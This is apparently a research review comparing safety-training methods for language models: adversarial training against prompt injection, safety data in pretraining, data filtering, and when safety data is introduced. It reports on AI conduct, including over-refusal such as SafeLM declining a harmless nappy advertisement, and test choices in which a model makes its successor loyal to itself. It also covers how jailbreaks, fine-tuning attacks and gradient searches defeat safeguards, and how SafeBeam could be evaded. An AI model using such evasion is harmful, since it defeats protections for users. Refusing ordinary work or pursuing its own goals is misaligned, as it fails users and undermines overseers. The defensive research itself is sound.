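Training GPT-Red took roughly as much compute as all the reinforcement learning for a GPT-5 model. If OpenAI had used GPT-Red for only one model, it would have about doubled the compute for that model's reinforcement learning, not counting the compute needed to generate attacks. OpenAI can reduce the added compute per model by using GPT-Red for several models, as long as its attacks remain useful.

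Over-refusal is harder to assess. A model trained against injections might ignore instructions it should follow, such as steps in a file that a user has told it to carry out. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no results. OpenAI's announcement says normal capabilities "remain unaffected", also without figures. The missing figures matter because self-play can harm ordinary performance. When Liu and colleagues left ordinary conversations out of self-play training, Qwen's conversation win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. OpenAI's training had some protection against this, because it rewarded defenders for completing their original tasks and trained GPT-5.6 on many ordinary tasks.

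OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and handles harmful ones more safely. That comparison covers requests on sensitive topics, so it does not show whether Astra wrongly ignores legitimate instructions in files or web pages. It also compares two models that differ in many ways.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's system cards show a similar improvement during 2026. According to VentureBeat, the February card reports that a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

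A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did far better on a Gray Swan benchmark of 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and close to zero even with 100. The single-attempt rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was about 18%. OpenAI and Anthropic used different scenarios and attackers in their tests, so these figures can't show which company's training works better.

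## Putting safety data into pretraining instead of adding it afterwards

Most of the language-model defences described so far begin after pretraining, but researchers have also tried to build protection into pretraining. They usually change the text a model learns from, though at least one project attacked the model while it was still learning language.

### Attacking word embeddings during pretraining

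Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, introduced a method called ALUM and tested it on BERT, a model from 2018. BERT learns to fill in words hidden from a passage, and developers then fine-tune it for tasks such as answering questions about a text. Like the continuous attacks on chat models, ALUM makes small changes to the words' embeddings. With f(x) as the model's predictions for input x, it minimises the average of:

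L(f(x), y) + α × [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), f(x)) ]

The first part is the ordinary loss. The second penalises the model when a small change δ alters its predictions. It compares the model's prediction under attack with its own prediction for the unaltered text, whereas Mądry and colleagues compared the attacked prediction with the correct label. This suits language because several words often fit a gap. If the hidden word in "she poured a cup of ___" is "tea", "coffee" is still a reasonable prediction. Liu and colleagues set α to 10, which put a lot of weight on stable predictions during pretraining.

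To save compute, Liu and colleagues used adversarial training only in the second half of a million-step run, with one attack step per update. Each adversarial update needs two extra forward passes and one extra backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, an adversarial update takes about 2.3 times as much as an ordinary one. The whole run therefore took about as much compute as 1.67 million ordinary steps, and they trained a second ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps as a control.

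The table gives scores after ordinary fine-tuning. The first column shows scores on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the other three show scores on tests with deliberately difficult or misleading questions.

| Pretraining | Standard inference | Hard inference (ANLI) | Reading with distracting sentences | Choosing a plausible ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 million steps | 84.5% | 47.4% | 54.0% | 39.5% |
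| Ordinary, 1.6 million steps | 85.0% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 40.3% |
| ALUM in the second half | 85.8% | 50.1% | 60.4% | 44.0% |

ALUM improved every score, including the one for ordinary text, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. It also helped when it started after ordinary pretraining had finished. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, with ALUM for another 100,000 steps, and its score on the hard inference test rose from 49.7% to 57.0%. Extra training without attacks did not improve RoBERTa on the standard version of the task, but Liu and colleagues do not report that comparison for the hard version.

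No run used ALUM from the first step, and the ordinary models received no adversarial training. The experiments therefore match compute but do not compare early adversarial training with an equal amount added later. The test questions were also fixed in advance, so they provide little evidence about how the models would handle an attacker who adapts to them.

### Marking good and bad text throughout pretraining

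Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared early and late training more directly in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three kinds of output: offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Automatic tools, rather than human judges, scored every sentence or line of the training data.

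The best of the five methods was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on its score. "Thanks for your help" would get the good marker and "You're an idiot" the bad one. The model learns from both sentences, but it also learns which marker goes with which kind of text. When people use the model, it generates text after a good marker.

On the offensive language task, conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding, but not on writing working code. Removing the bad documents was often nearly as effective at preventing bad output, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three tasks.

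Korbak and colleagues made the late versions by taking models trained normally on 50% or 90% of the data and using feedback only for the rest. All versions were trained on the same total number of tokens. The table shows how much personal information the models produced, measured as detected items per character.

| When feedback began | Tokens with feedback | Personal information score |
|---|---|---|
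| From the start | 3.3 billion | 0.0013 |
| After 50% of training | 1.7 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of training | 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

Starting early gave the best result, but it also meant at least twice as much training with human feedback. The score improved steadily as that amount grew, so the table would look much the same if timing made no difference. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. Even the smallest amount added late, 10% of training, is far larger than the share developers typically spent on fine-tuning at the time.

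They also had another language model write new prompts against each finished model, building on the prompts that had worked best so far. This makes the test adaptive, unlike most tests of safety data. A model trained with feedback from the start leaked as much personal information after ten rounds of attack as a fine-tuned model did after one. But its output was still getting worse at that point and had not begun to level off. They did not test whether the effects of either kind of training would last through later fine-tuning on other data.

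### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several kinds of safety data in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, called SafeLM. Their method has four main steps:

1. **Filtering.** Classifiers rate each web page from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Pages rated 0 stay as they are.
2. **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrites pages rated 1 to 3 to add context and explain the danger. For example, it turned the caption of a photograph of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
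3. **Refusal examples.** Pages rated 4 or 5 become conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person declines and explains why. A second version turns these conversations into articles about ethics, which the researchers call moral education.
4. **Harmfulness tags.** The training program inserts a special warning token at random places in unsafe text, taking up 5% of its length. As the finished model writes, a search method considers several continuations and discards the half that are most likely to lead to the tag.

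Before any post-training, the safety-pretrained model completed harmful prompts 11% of the time, compared with 44% for an ordinary model. After the same safety training, both models rarely gave harmful answers. The difference returned when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. The table shows attack success after that fine-tuning, and each row from the third onwards adds to the one above.

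| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rephrased pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal conversations | 25.1% | – |
| With moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With tags and the search that uses them | 8.4% | – |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model less safe, perhaps because it had no examples of what to refuse. Refusal conversations lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral education by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain. The order in which they added the data may affect how much each kind seems to contribute.

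The comparison with ordinary post-training does not control for the amount of safety data. Both models had the same post-training, but SafeLM had already been trained on an enormous amount of extra safety data, including about 100 billion tokens of rephrased text. Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during instruction training, which left attack success at about 30% after the mathematics fine-tuning. That model saw far fewer tagged examples, and its pretraining was ordinary, so it also seems to have missed the rephrased pages and refusals, which had lowered the rate to 20.0% on their own.

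Other researchers have found SafeLM less robust against deliberate attacks. When Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on harmful examples in *Beyond Safe Data*, its attack success rate rose above 75%, or above 60% with the tag-based search. They also found that it refused many ordinary requests, such as one for an advertisement for a more comfortable nappy, which it declined on the grounds that it couldn't help promote children's products. On a test of following precise instructions it scored 13%, compared with 27% for their own ordinary model. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in needless refusals, but they tested harmless requests about sensitive topics, which are only a small part of what people ask.

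### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that has never learned a dangerous fact can't reveal it from memory, even if its refusals fail. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, and measured the models' knowledge with questions on related but harmless science.

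The filter first finds documents that contain at least two listed terms, such as names of pathogens. In the milder version of the final training stage, a small classifier then checks those documents and keeps the harmless ones. The stricter version removes everything the list catches, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

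O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 24,000 relevant scientific documents. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, whereas fine-tuning had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breakers, even in combination with latent adversarial training, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the missing material.

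This is the strongest evidence discussed here that a change to pretraining data has durable effects. It doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because filtering withholds information, while circuit breakers try to suppress information the model has already learned. Filtering can't be applied later at the same dose, since a developer can't withhold a document the model has already been trained on.

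Ten thousand steps is also a limited attack. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. The research dataset they used and its companion tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to collect.

Filtering does not help if someone supplies the missing information. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it almost as easily as any other model. Adding circuit breakers prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.

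The researchers also added false biology documents to the last stage of training, so that the model would learn wrong answers in place of the ones filtering had removed. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Knowledge and behaviour respond differently to filtering

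Filtering worked well for O'Brien and colleagues but made Maini and colleagues' models less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters had different targets. Knowledge of how to grow a virus depends on precise facts found in relatively few documents. Being rude or trying to help with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. When O'Brien's team tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

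Some bad data in pretraining may even make a model's behaviour easier to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) studies models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text. Models that had seen more of it produced more toxic text at first, but were better at recognising toxicity and easier to correct afterwards. Their internal representation of toxicity also overlapped less with other features. If a model represents insults and informal speech in nearly the same way, suppressing insults will also make it stiff and formal. Separate representations allow a correction to remove the insults without this side effect. Beyond some amount, however, more toxic data can make the model harder to correct.

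This complicates the case for starting early, because what the model learned in pretraining mattered a great deal by making a late correction work better. The study varied the amount of toxic text but not the timing of safety training, so it doesn't compare early safety training with late.

Even for knowledge, a filter has to remove more than the dangerous statements. Li and colleagues showed this in an artificial world of invented drugs, where they controlled everything a small model read. They counted "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe to learn, since a patient might ask about side effects, but counted telling someone which drug causes heart failure as harmful. They removed every statement of the harmful kind and trained the model to refuse questions that asked for them.

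The model could still infer the answers by reversing the remaining statements. It gave the harmful answer 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the start of its response, and 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such drop, probably because the text they removed covered a small and fairly separate part of what their models needed to learn.

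### Training a model to judge its own text

Li and colleagues' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps the original text and adds short safety labels to it. They split each document into passages of around 100 words, and a small classifier labels each passage as safe or as a particular kind of unsafe content. They insert the label right after the passage. If the label is unsafe, they also add the marker that normally signals the end of a text, although the rest of the document still follows. The model therefore learns during pretraining to check what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe. Post-training uses answers with the same kind of labels.

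They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested every combination of including or omitting the labels in pretraining and post-training. The table shows the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. GCG is the gradient search for adversarial text described earlier, which they ran on two sets of requests.

| Labels in pretraining | Labels in post-training | Harmful opening supplied | GCG, first set | GCG, second set |
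|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| yes | no | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| no | yes | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| yes | yes | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Pretraining on the labels did not help by itself, because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without them. Late training alone achieved most of the reduction. Using both was clearly best and hardly affected the model's general ability.

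The amounts of safety data were again very unequal. The models in the last two rows had similar post-training, but the one in the last row had also seen hundreds of millions of labels during pretraining. A further experiment with smaller models suggests that the number of labels matters. Supplying a harmful opening worked 21% of the time with a label every 100 words, 39% with labels 300 words apart and 33% with labels 1,000 words apart, so the success rate did not rise steadily as labels became sparser.

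Matching such a dose late in training would take a lot of extra training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which also trains models to write reflections on documents, describes a final stage designed to contain as many reflections as a full pretraining run. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this stage took 14,585 steps, compared with about 5,000 for the stage it replaced. The new stage also reintroduced harmful documents while the learning rate was falling to zero, so matching the number of reflections does not isolate the effect of timing.

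Pretraining on the safety labels made the labeling behavior harder to remove, though the test restricted what attackers could do. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers could fine-tune the model only through the developer's service. The developer could then mix about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and make every answer begin with a safety label. Under these conditions, a model that had learned the labels only in post-training quickly lost them when fine-tuned on harmful examples, but attacks on a model that had also seen them in pretraining succeeded 7% of the time.

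Without the developer's two precautions, the rate rose to 79.5%. Even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to about 21%. An attacker with the weights could therefore remove most of the protection, even though the model had trained on safety data from the first step.

### Documents about well-behaved AI, early and late

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the training data affects how safe a model is. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and asked them to choose between two actions in situations such as designing their own successor. One action was acceptable, and the other served goals the developers would not want, such as making the successor loyal to the model itself.

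Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from its training data lowered this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well lowered it to 9%. The documents covered the same situations as these test questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on other questions without matching documents. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

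They then varied when the documents appeared. They trained one model on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining, and others on about 500 million, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. Before post-training, adding the documents later had the larger effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the extra stage.

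The first model trained on eleven times as many documents and started on them earlier, but it ended up only two points better, which strengthens the case for late training. Its average score on seven ability tests was also slightly lower, at 45%, compared with 47% for both late versions and 49% for the ordinary model. A developer can also repeat a short final stage much more easily than a full training run, which took about 20,000 processor-hours.

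The late documents led before post-training but fell behind after it, which could mean that the early ones had a more lasting effect. However, Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so a two-point difference may be due to chance. A test with equal amounts of early and late documents could show whether the effect of the late ones fades faster. All of these models were trained on the documents before post-training, so the experiment compares early with late pretraining. It does not show that the documents would work as well if a developer added them to a finished chat model.

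The model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more of the bad behaviour may have made it easier to correct in post-training, as with toxic text.

In further tests, the benefit of the good documents survived harmless fine-tuning, but the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave much more widely. The post-training in these experiments also left out the long reinforcement learning used for current reasoning models. In OpenAI's tests, that reinforcement learning weakened some of the documents' effects.

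## An experiment that varied when safety data enters pretraining

Tice and colleagues compared safety documents spread throughout pretraining with documents added near its end. Sam and colleagues varied the safety data's starting point in smaller steps. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic textbooks. The safety data, from Maini and colleagues, included rewritten harmful pages, refusal conversations and harmfulness tags.

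One model trained from the first step on a mix that included this safety data. Two others trained only on safe text at first, then switched to the mix, one after 20% of the tokens and the other after 60%. The fourth trained only on safe text throughout, and Sam and colleagues label it as a start at 100%. All four then had the same post-training, a single pass over ordinary conversations, refusals and examples of jailbreaks.

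### Two ways of generating an answer

Sam and colleagues tested two ways of generating an answer from a model's next-token probabilities. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely, favouring the likelier ones. SafeBeam, a search method that Maini and colleagues introduced, also uses the model's own predictions of the harmfulness tag.

Since the tag makes up about 5% of unsafe text in pretraining, a well-trained model should give it a probability of around 5% within such text and close to zero elsewhere. SafeBeam writes ten partial answers at once. It checks how likely the tag is to come next in each, discards the half with the highest probabilities and continues with the rest.

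Suppose SafeBeam is choosing among four partial answers to a request for help with a burglary, and the tag's probabilities are 5%, 4%, 0.3% and 0.1%. It drops the first two. But it only compares the answers with one another, so if all four had probabilities near 5%, it would still keep two that were probably harmful. A company could also stop the model whenever it produces the tag and show a standard refusal instead.

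SafeBeam protects a model only while the developer controls how it generates text, because anyone who has the weights can switch to ordinary sampling. It also gets little signal from the model trained only on safe text, which never saw the tag in pretraining.

### The safest starting point at each stage

The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate in each test.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
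|---|---|---|
| Base model, completing harmful prompts | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Attack optimised against each model | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences after post-training were small, so a developer who tested only the finished chat models would have seen little reason to prefer one starting point to another. Sam and colleagues plot those results on a scale that ends at 6%, because refusal training had made all four models fairly safe against the harmful requests in standard tests. The scale runs to 35% for the base models and to 60% for models trained for one pass on a set of school mathematics problems. Safety data in pretraining showed the clearest benefit in this last test.

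For the optimised attack, Sam and colleagues ran a new gradient search against each model for text that would make it begin its answer with "Sure". Under ordinary sampling, the point at which safety data entered pretraining made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, the models that got safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were much harder to attack than the one that got it from the start, which the researchers found surprising.

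However, the search adapted its text to the model but did not take SafeBeam into account. An attacker who knew about SafeBeam could also look for text that keeps the tag's probability low, and might then get past the models that did best in this test.

### Ability, over-refusal and internal features

Introducing safety data early did not noticeably reduce ability. On seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, the average score was 37.2% for the model that started safety data at 0% of pretraining, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% for the model trained only on safe text. These scores differ by at most 1.6 points, which is too little to show that starting early improves ability.

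To measure over-refusal, Sam and colleagues gave the models harmless everyday requests and had another language model judge the answers. Under ordinary sampling, models given safety data earlier in pretraining complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, these models refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful when they complied. The researchers suggest that training with the tags for longer taught these models to recognise harmful text more accurately, so SafeBeam kept better partial answers.

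They also fitted probes to the models' internal activity to measure how well it separated safe from harmful web text. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful passage higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With tags in the data, the model whose safety data started at 0% of pretraining had the best separation. Without tags, starting earlier helped only slightly.

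These differences were small too. The plotted scale for the base models' final layer runs only from 0.785 to 0.815, so the best model would correctly order about three more pairs in every hundred than the worst. The probes were also trained on the same kind of safety ratings used to choose which pages to tag, so they tested a distinction that training with the tags had directly taught.

Better separation did not reliably lead to safer behaviour. The model that started at 0% had the clearest internal distinction, yet under ordinary sampling it was often less safe than the models that started later. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened refusals but left the internal distinction intact. SafeBeam may have favoured the early start because it uses the model's predictions of harm directly, instead of relying on the model to act on them.

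### How the conclusion changed

Sam and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their January 2026 paper that "introducing interventions earlier generally yields more robust models". They withdrew this general claim when they revised the paper in February, concluding that the best starting point depends on how the model generates text. A delay of 20% to 60% was often best for ordinary sampling, while an immediate start was usually best for SafeBeam.

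The January results already suggested this. One paragraph opened with the claim that earlier safety data consistently made base models safer, but the safest models it reported were those that first saw safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The paper used "early" in different places for starts at 0%, 20% and 60%. If "early" covers all three, the claim means little more than that some safety data in pretraining was better than none.

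Other researchers still cite the work to support starting early. In May 2026, *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues) cited it as showing that safety interventions work better the earlier they begin. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites Sam and colleagues and Maini and colleagues for the claim that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. The four-model experiment can't establish that claim, because all four models had the same post-training and none learned safe behaviour only in pretraining.

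### Why a delay might help

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more durably if it first absorbs general knowledge from safe text. They compare this to how people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars and tragedies. A model that can already follow a description of a crime may learn more from an explanation of why the crime is dangerous. They also say that safety data introduced too early or too heavily could constrain the model too much and make it less useful, although the ability scores show no sign of this.

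Image classifiers offer only a partial parallel, since delaying the attacks there mainly saved compute.

A 20% delay amounts to 120 billion tokens, by which time a model of this size can already write fluent text. Sam and colleagues did not test any starting point between 0% and 20%, so a much shorter delay might work just as well. They also did not check during training whether models with more general knowledge learned more from the safety data.

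### Timing and dose change together

The main difficulty in interpreting the experiment is that models that started on safety data later also saw less of it. The four models started training on the mix that contains safety data after 0%, 20%, 60% and 100% of their 600 billion tokens of pretraining, so they saw 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens of that mix. Most of the mix is ordinary text, but if its composition stayed the same, the amounts of safety data were in the ratio 5 : 4 : 2 : 0.

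Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not increase steadily with the amount of safety data. This fairly answers the simplest objection, that more safety data always helps and timing makes no difference. If that were true, the model that started at 0% would have been safest in every test, but it often was not under ordinary sampling.

But the best dose could lie in the middle. Suppose attack success rates were 40%, 22%, 20% and 25% for doses of 0, 240, 480 and 600 billion tokens. A short delay might help, or safety data might help only up to a point, after which more of it crowds out useful ordinary text. Because each starting point comes with only one dose, timing and dose could explain any pattern in the four results equally well.

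The reply is even weaker for SafeBeam. In three of the four tests, the model with the most safety data was the safest, as one would expect if only practice with the tags mattered.

The delayed models also trained on more purely safe text, which might have helped them for reasons unrelated to the delay. Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment cannot show whether early safety data would have a lasting effect by itself.

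Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The paper shows variation over five random seeds for ordinary sampling but none for SafeBeam, which always gives the same answer, so the variation seems to come from repeated sampling rather than repeated pretraining. Tice and colleagues, who also trained one model of each kind, cite research suggesting that training dynamics are fairly stable across seeds. That is more reassuring about large effects than about a ranking that depends on a few percentage points.

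### A design that would separate them

A better experiment would give several models the same 240 billion tokens of the mix and the same 360 billion tokens of safe text, and change only the order. One model would get the mix first and another would get it last, as the existing 60% model did. A third would get both in constant proportions throughout. Repeating this with more of the mix would show whether the best order depends on the amount.

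The model that got the mix last would still have seen safety data most recently. To control for this, researchers could save a small part of the mix and give it to every model at the end. They would also need to repeat each pretraining run, attack each finished model from scratch and include SafeBeam in the attack.

Each of the original runs used 32 processors for six or seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Testing three orders at two doses, with three repetitions of each combination, would take 18 runs, or about 90,000 processor-hours. That is more than four times what Tice and colleagues used for one of their larger models. It is a lot of computing for an academic group but little for a leading AI company.

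### Experiments that kept the dose equal

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, came closest to this design, though over a much shorter period of training. They made two copies of a one-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 49 billion tokens. Both copies then trained on the same 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, but in opposite orders. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

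Both copies then went through the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. The next stage, preference training on general conversations, weakened their refusals. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
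| XSTest | 50.7 | 34.8 |

With the same amount of safety text, refusals lasted better when that text came last. Putting it first may have given almost no protection. In the main experiment, a copy trained on 500 million tokens of web text and no safety text lost 11.7 points on AdvBench and 51.9 on XSTest, about the same as the copy that had the safety text first. Some BeaverTails requests overlap with the sources of the safety text, which could favour the copy that saw it more recently, but the other two sets show the same pattern.

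The benefit of the safety text appeared only after later training. In the main experiment, the copies with safety text and with web text differed by only about one point on refusal, ability and following instructions after instruction training. Preference training then cut refusals by an average of 24.0 points in the copy with safety text and 32.2 points in the copy with web text. The copies diverged in the same way when Lu and colleagues replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. They also reproduced the protective effect in a second model family.

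Both positions fell within the last 2% of pretraining, so these results suggest that what a model trains on last matters, not that starting at 60% is better than starting at 0%. The three models that Sam and colleagues trained with safety data did not differ in this respect, because they all ended on the same mix. Lu and colleagues counted refusals and did not attack the models, so their results concern only durability under further training.

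The protection also depended on the amount of safety text relative to earlier training. The safety text equaled about 1% of earlier training in the main experiment, and the protection almost disappeared when that share fell to a few hundredths of a percent. If the share matters rather than the absolute amount, a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3, would need about 59 billion tokens of safety text at the end.

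Feng and colleagues also kept the dose equal, but divided it between pretraining and post-training. They used texts about music instead of safety data, in amounts of 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, and trained each model on every text exactly once. Afterwards they fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured how well the models still predicted the music texts.

Models trained on all the music texts in post-training predicted them best at first, but forgot more during the chemistry training. Moving some of the texts into pretraining made the knowledge last longer, and splitting them between the two stages worked better than putting them all in either one. Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a network build specialised features that later training is less likely to disturb, while post-training puts those features to full use immediately.

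This does not contradict the result of Lu and colleagues. Both of their copies learned refusal in the same later instruction training and differed only in the order of the text just before it. Feng and colleagues compared exposure during pretraining with exposure in a dedicated later stage. However, knowledge of music differs from a tendency to refuse, and the models in this comparison were small, with 135 million parameters.

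### Larger models

No larger study has repeated the comparison of the four starting points. Tice and colleagues used models four times as large, but they also gave the early-trained model far more safety data than the late-trained ones.

Baines and colleagues tested models with up to 110 billion parameters and added between one million and one billion tokens of the documents, always after pretraining. Even large changes in this amount affected the models' behaviour less than a change in the later fine-tuning examples. The documents did help somewhat with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. They raised the rate at which the largest model followed two such rules from 19% to 53%, but the rate for a 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 26% to 37%.

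The type of later training also mattered. In a separate model, documents about the shipping charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Sam and colleagues used only supervised training after pretraining, so their ranking of starting points may not hold for models that go through long reinforcement learning.
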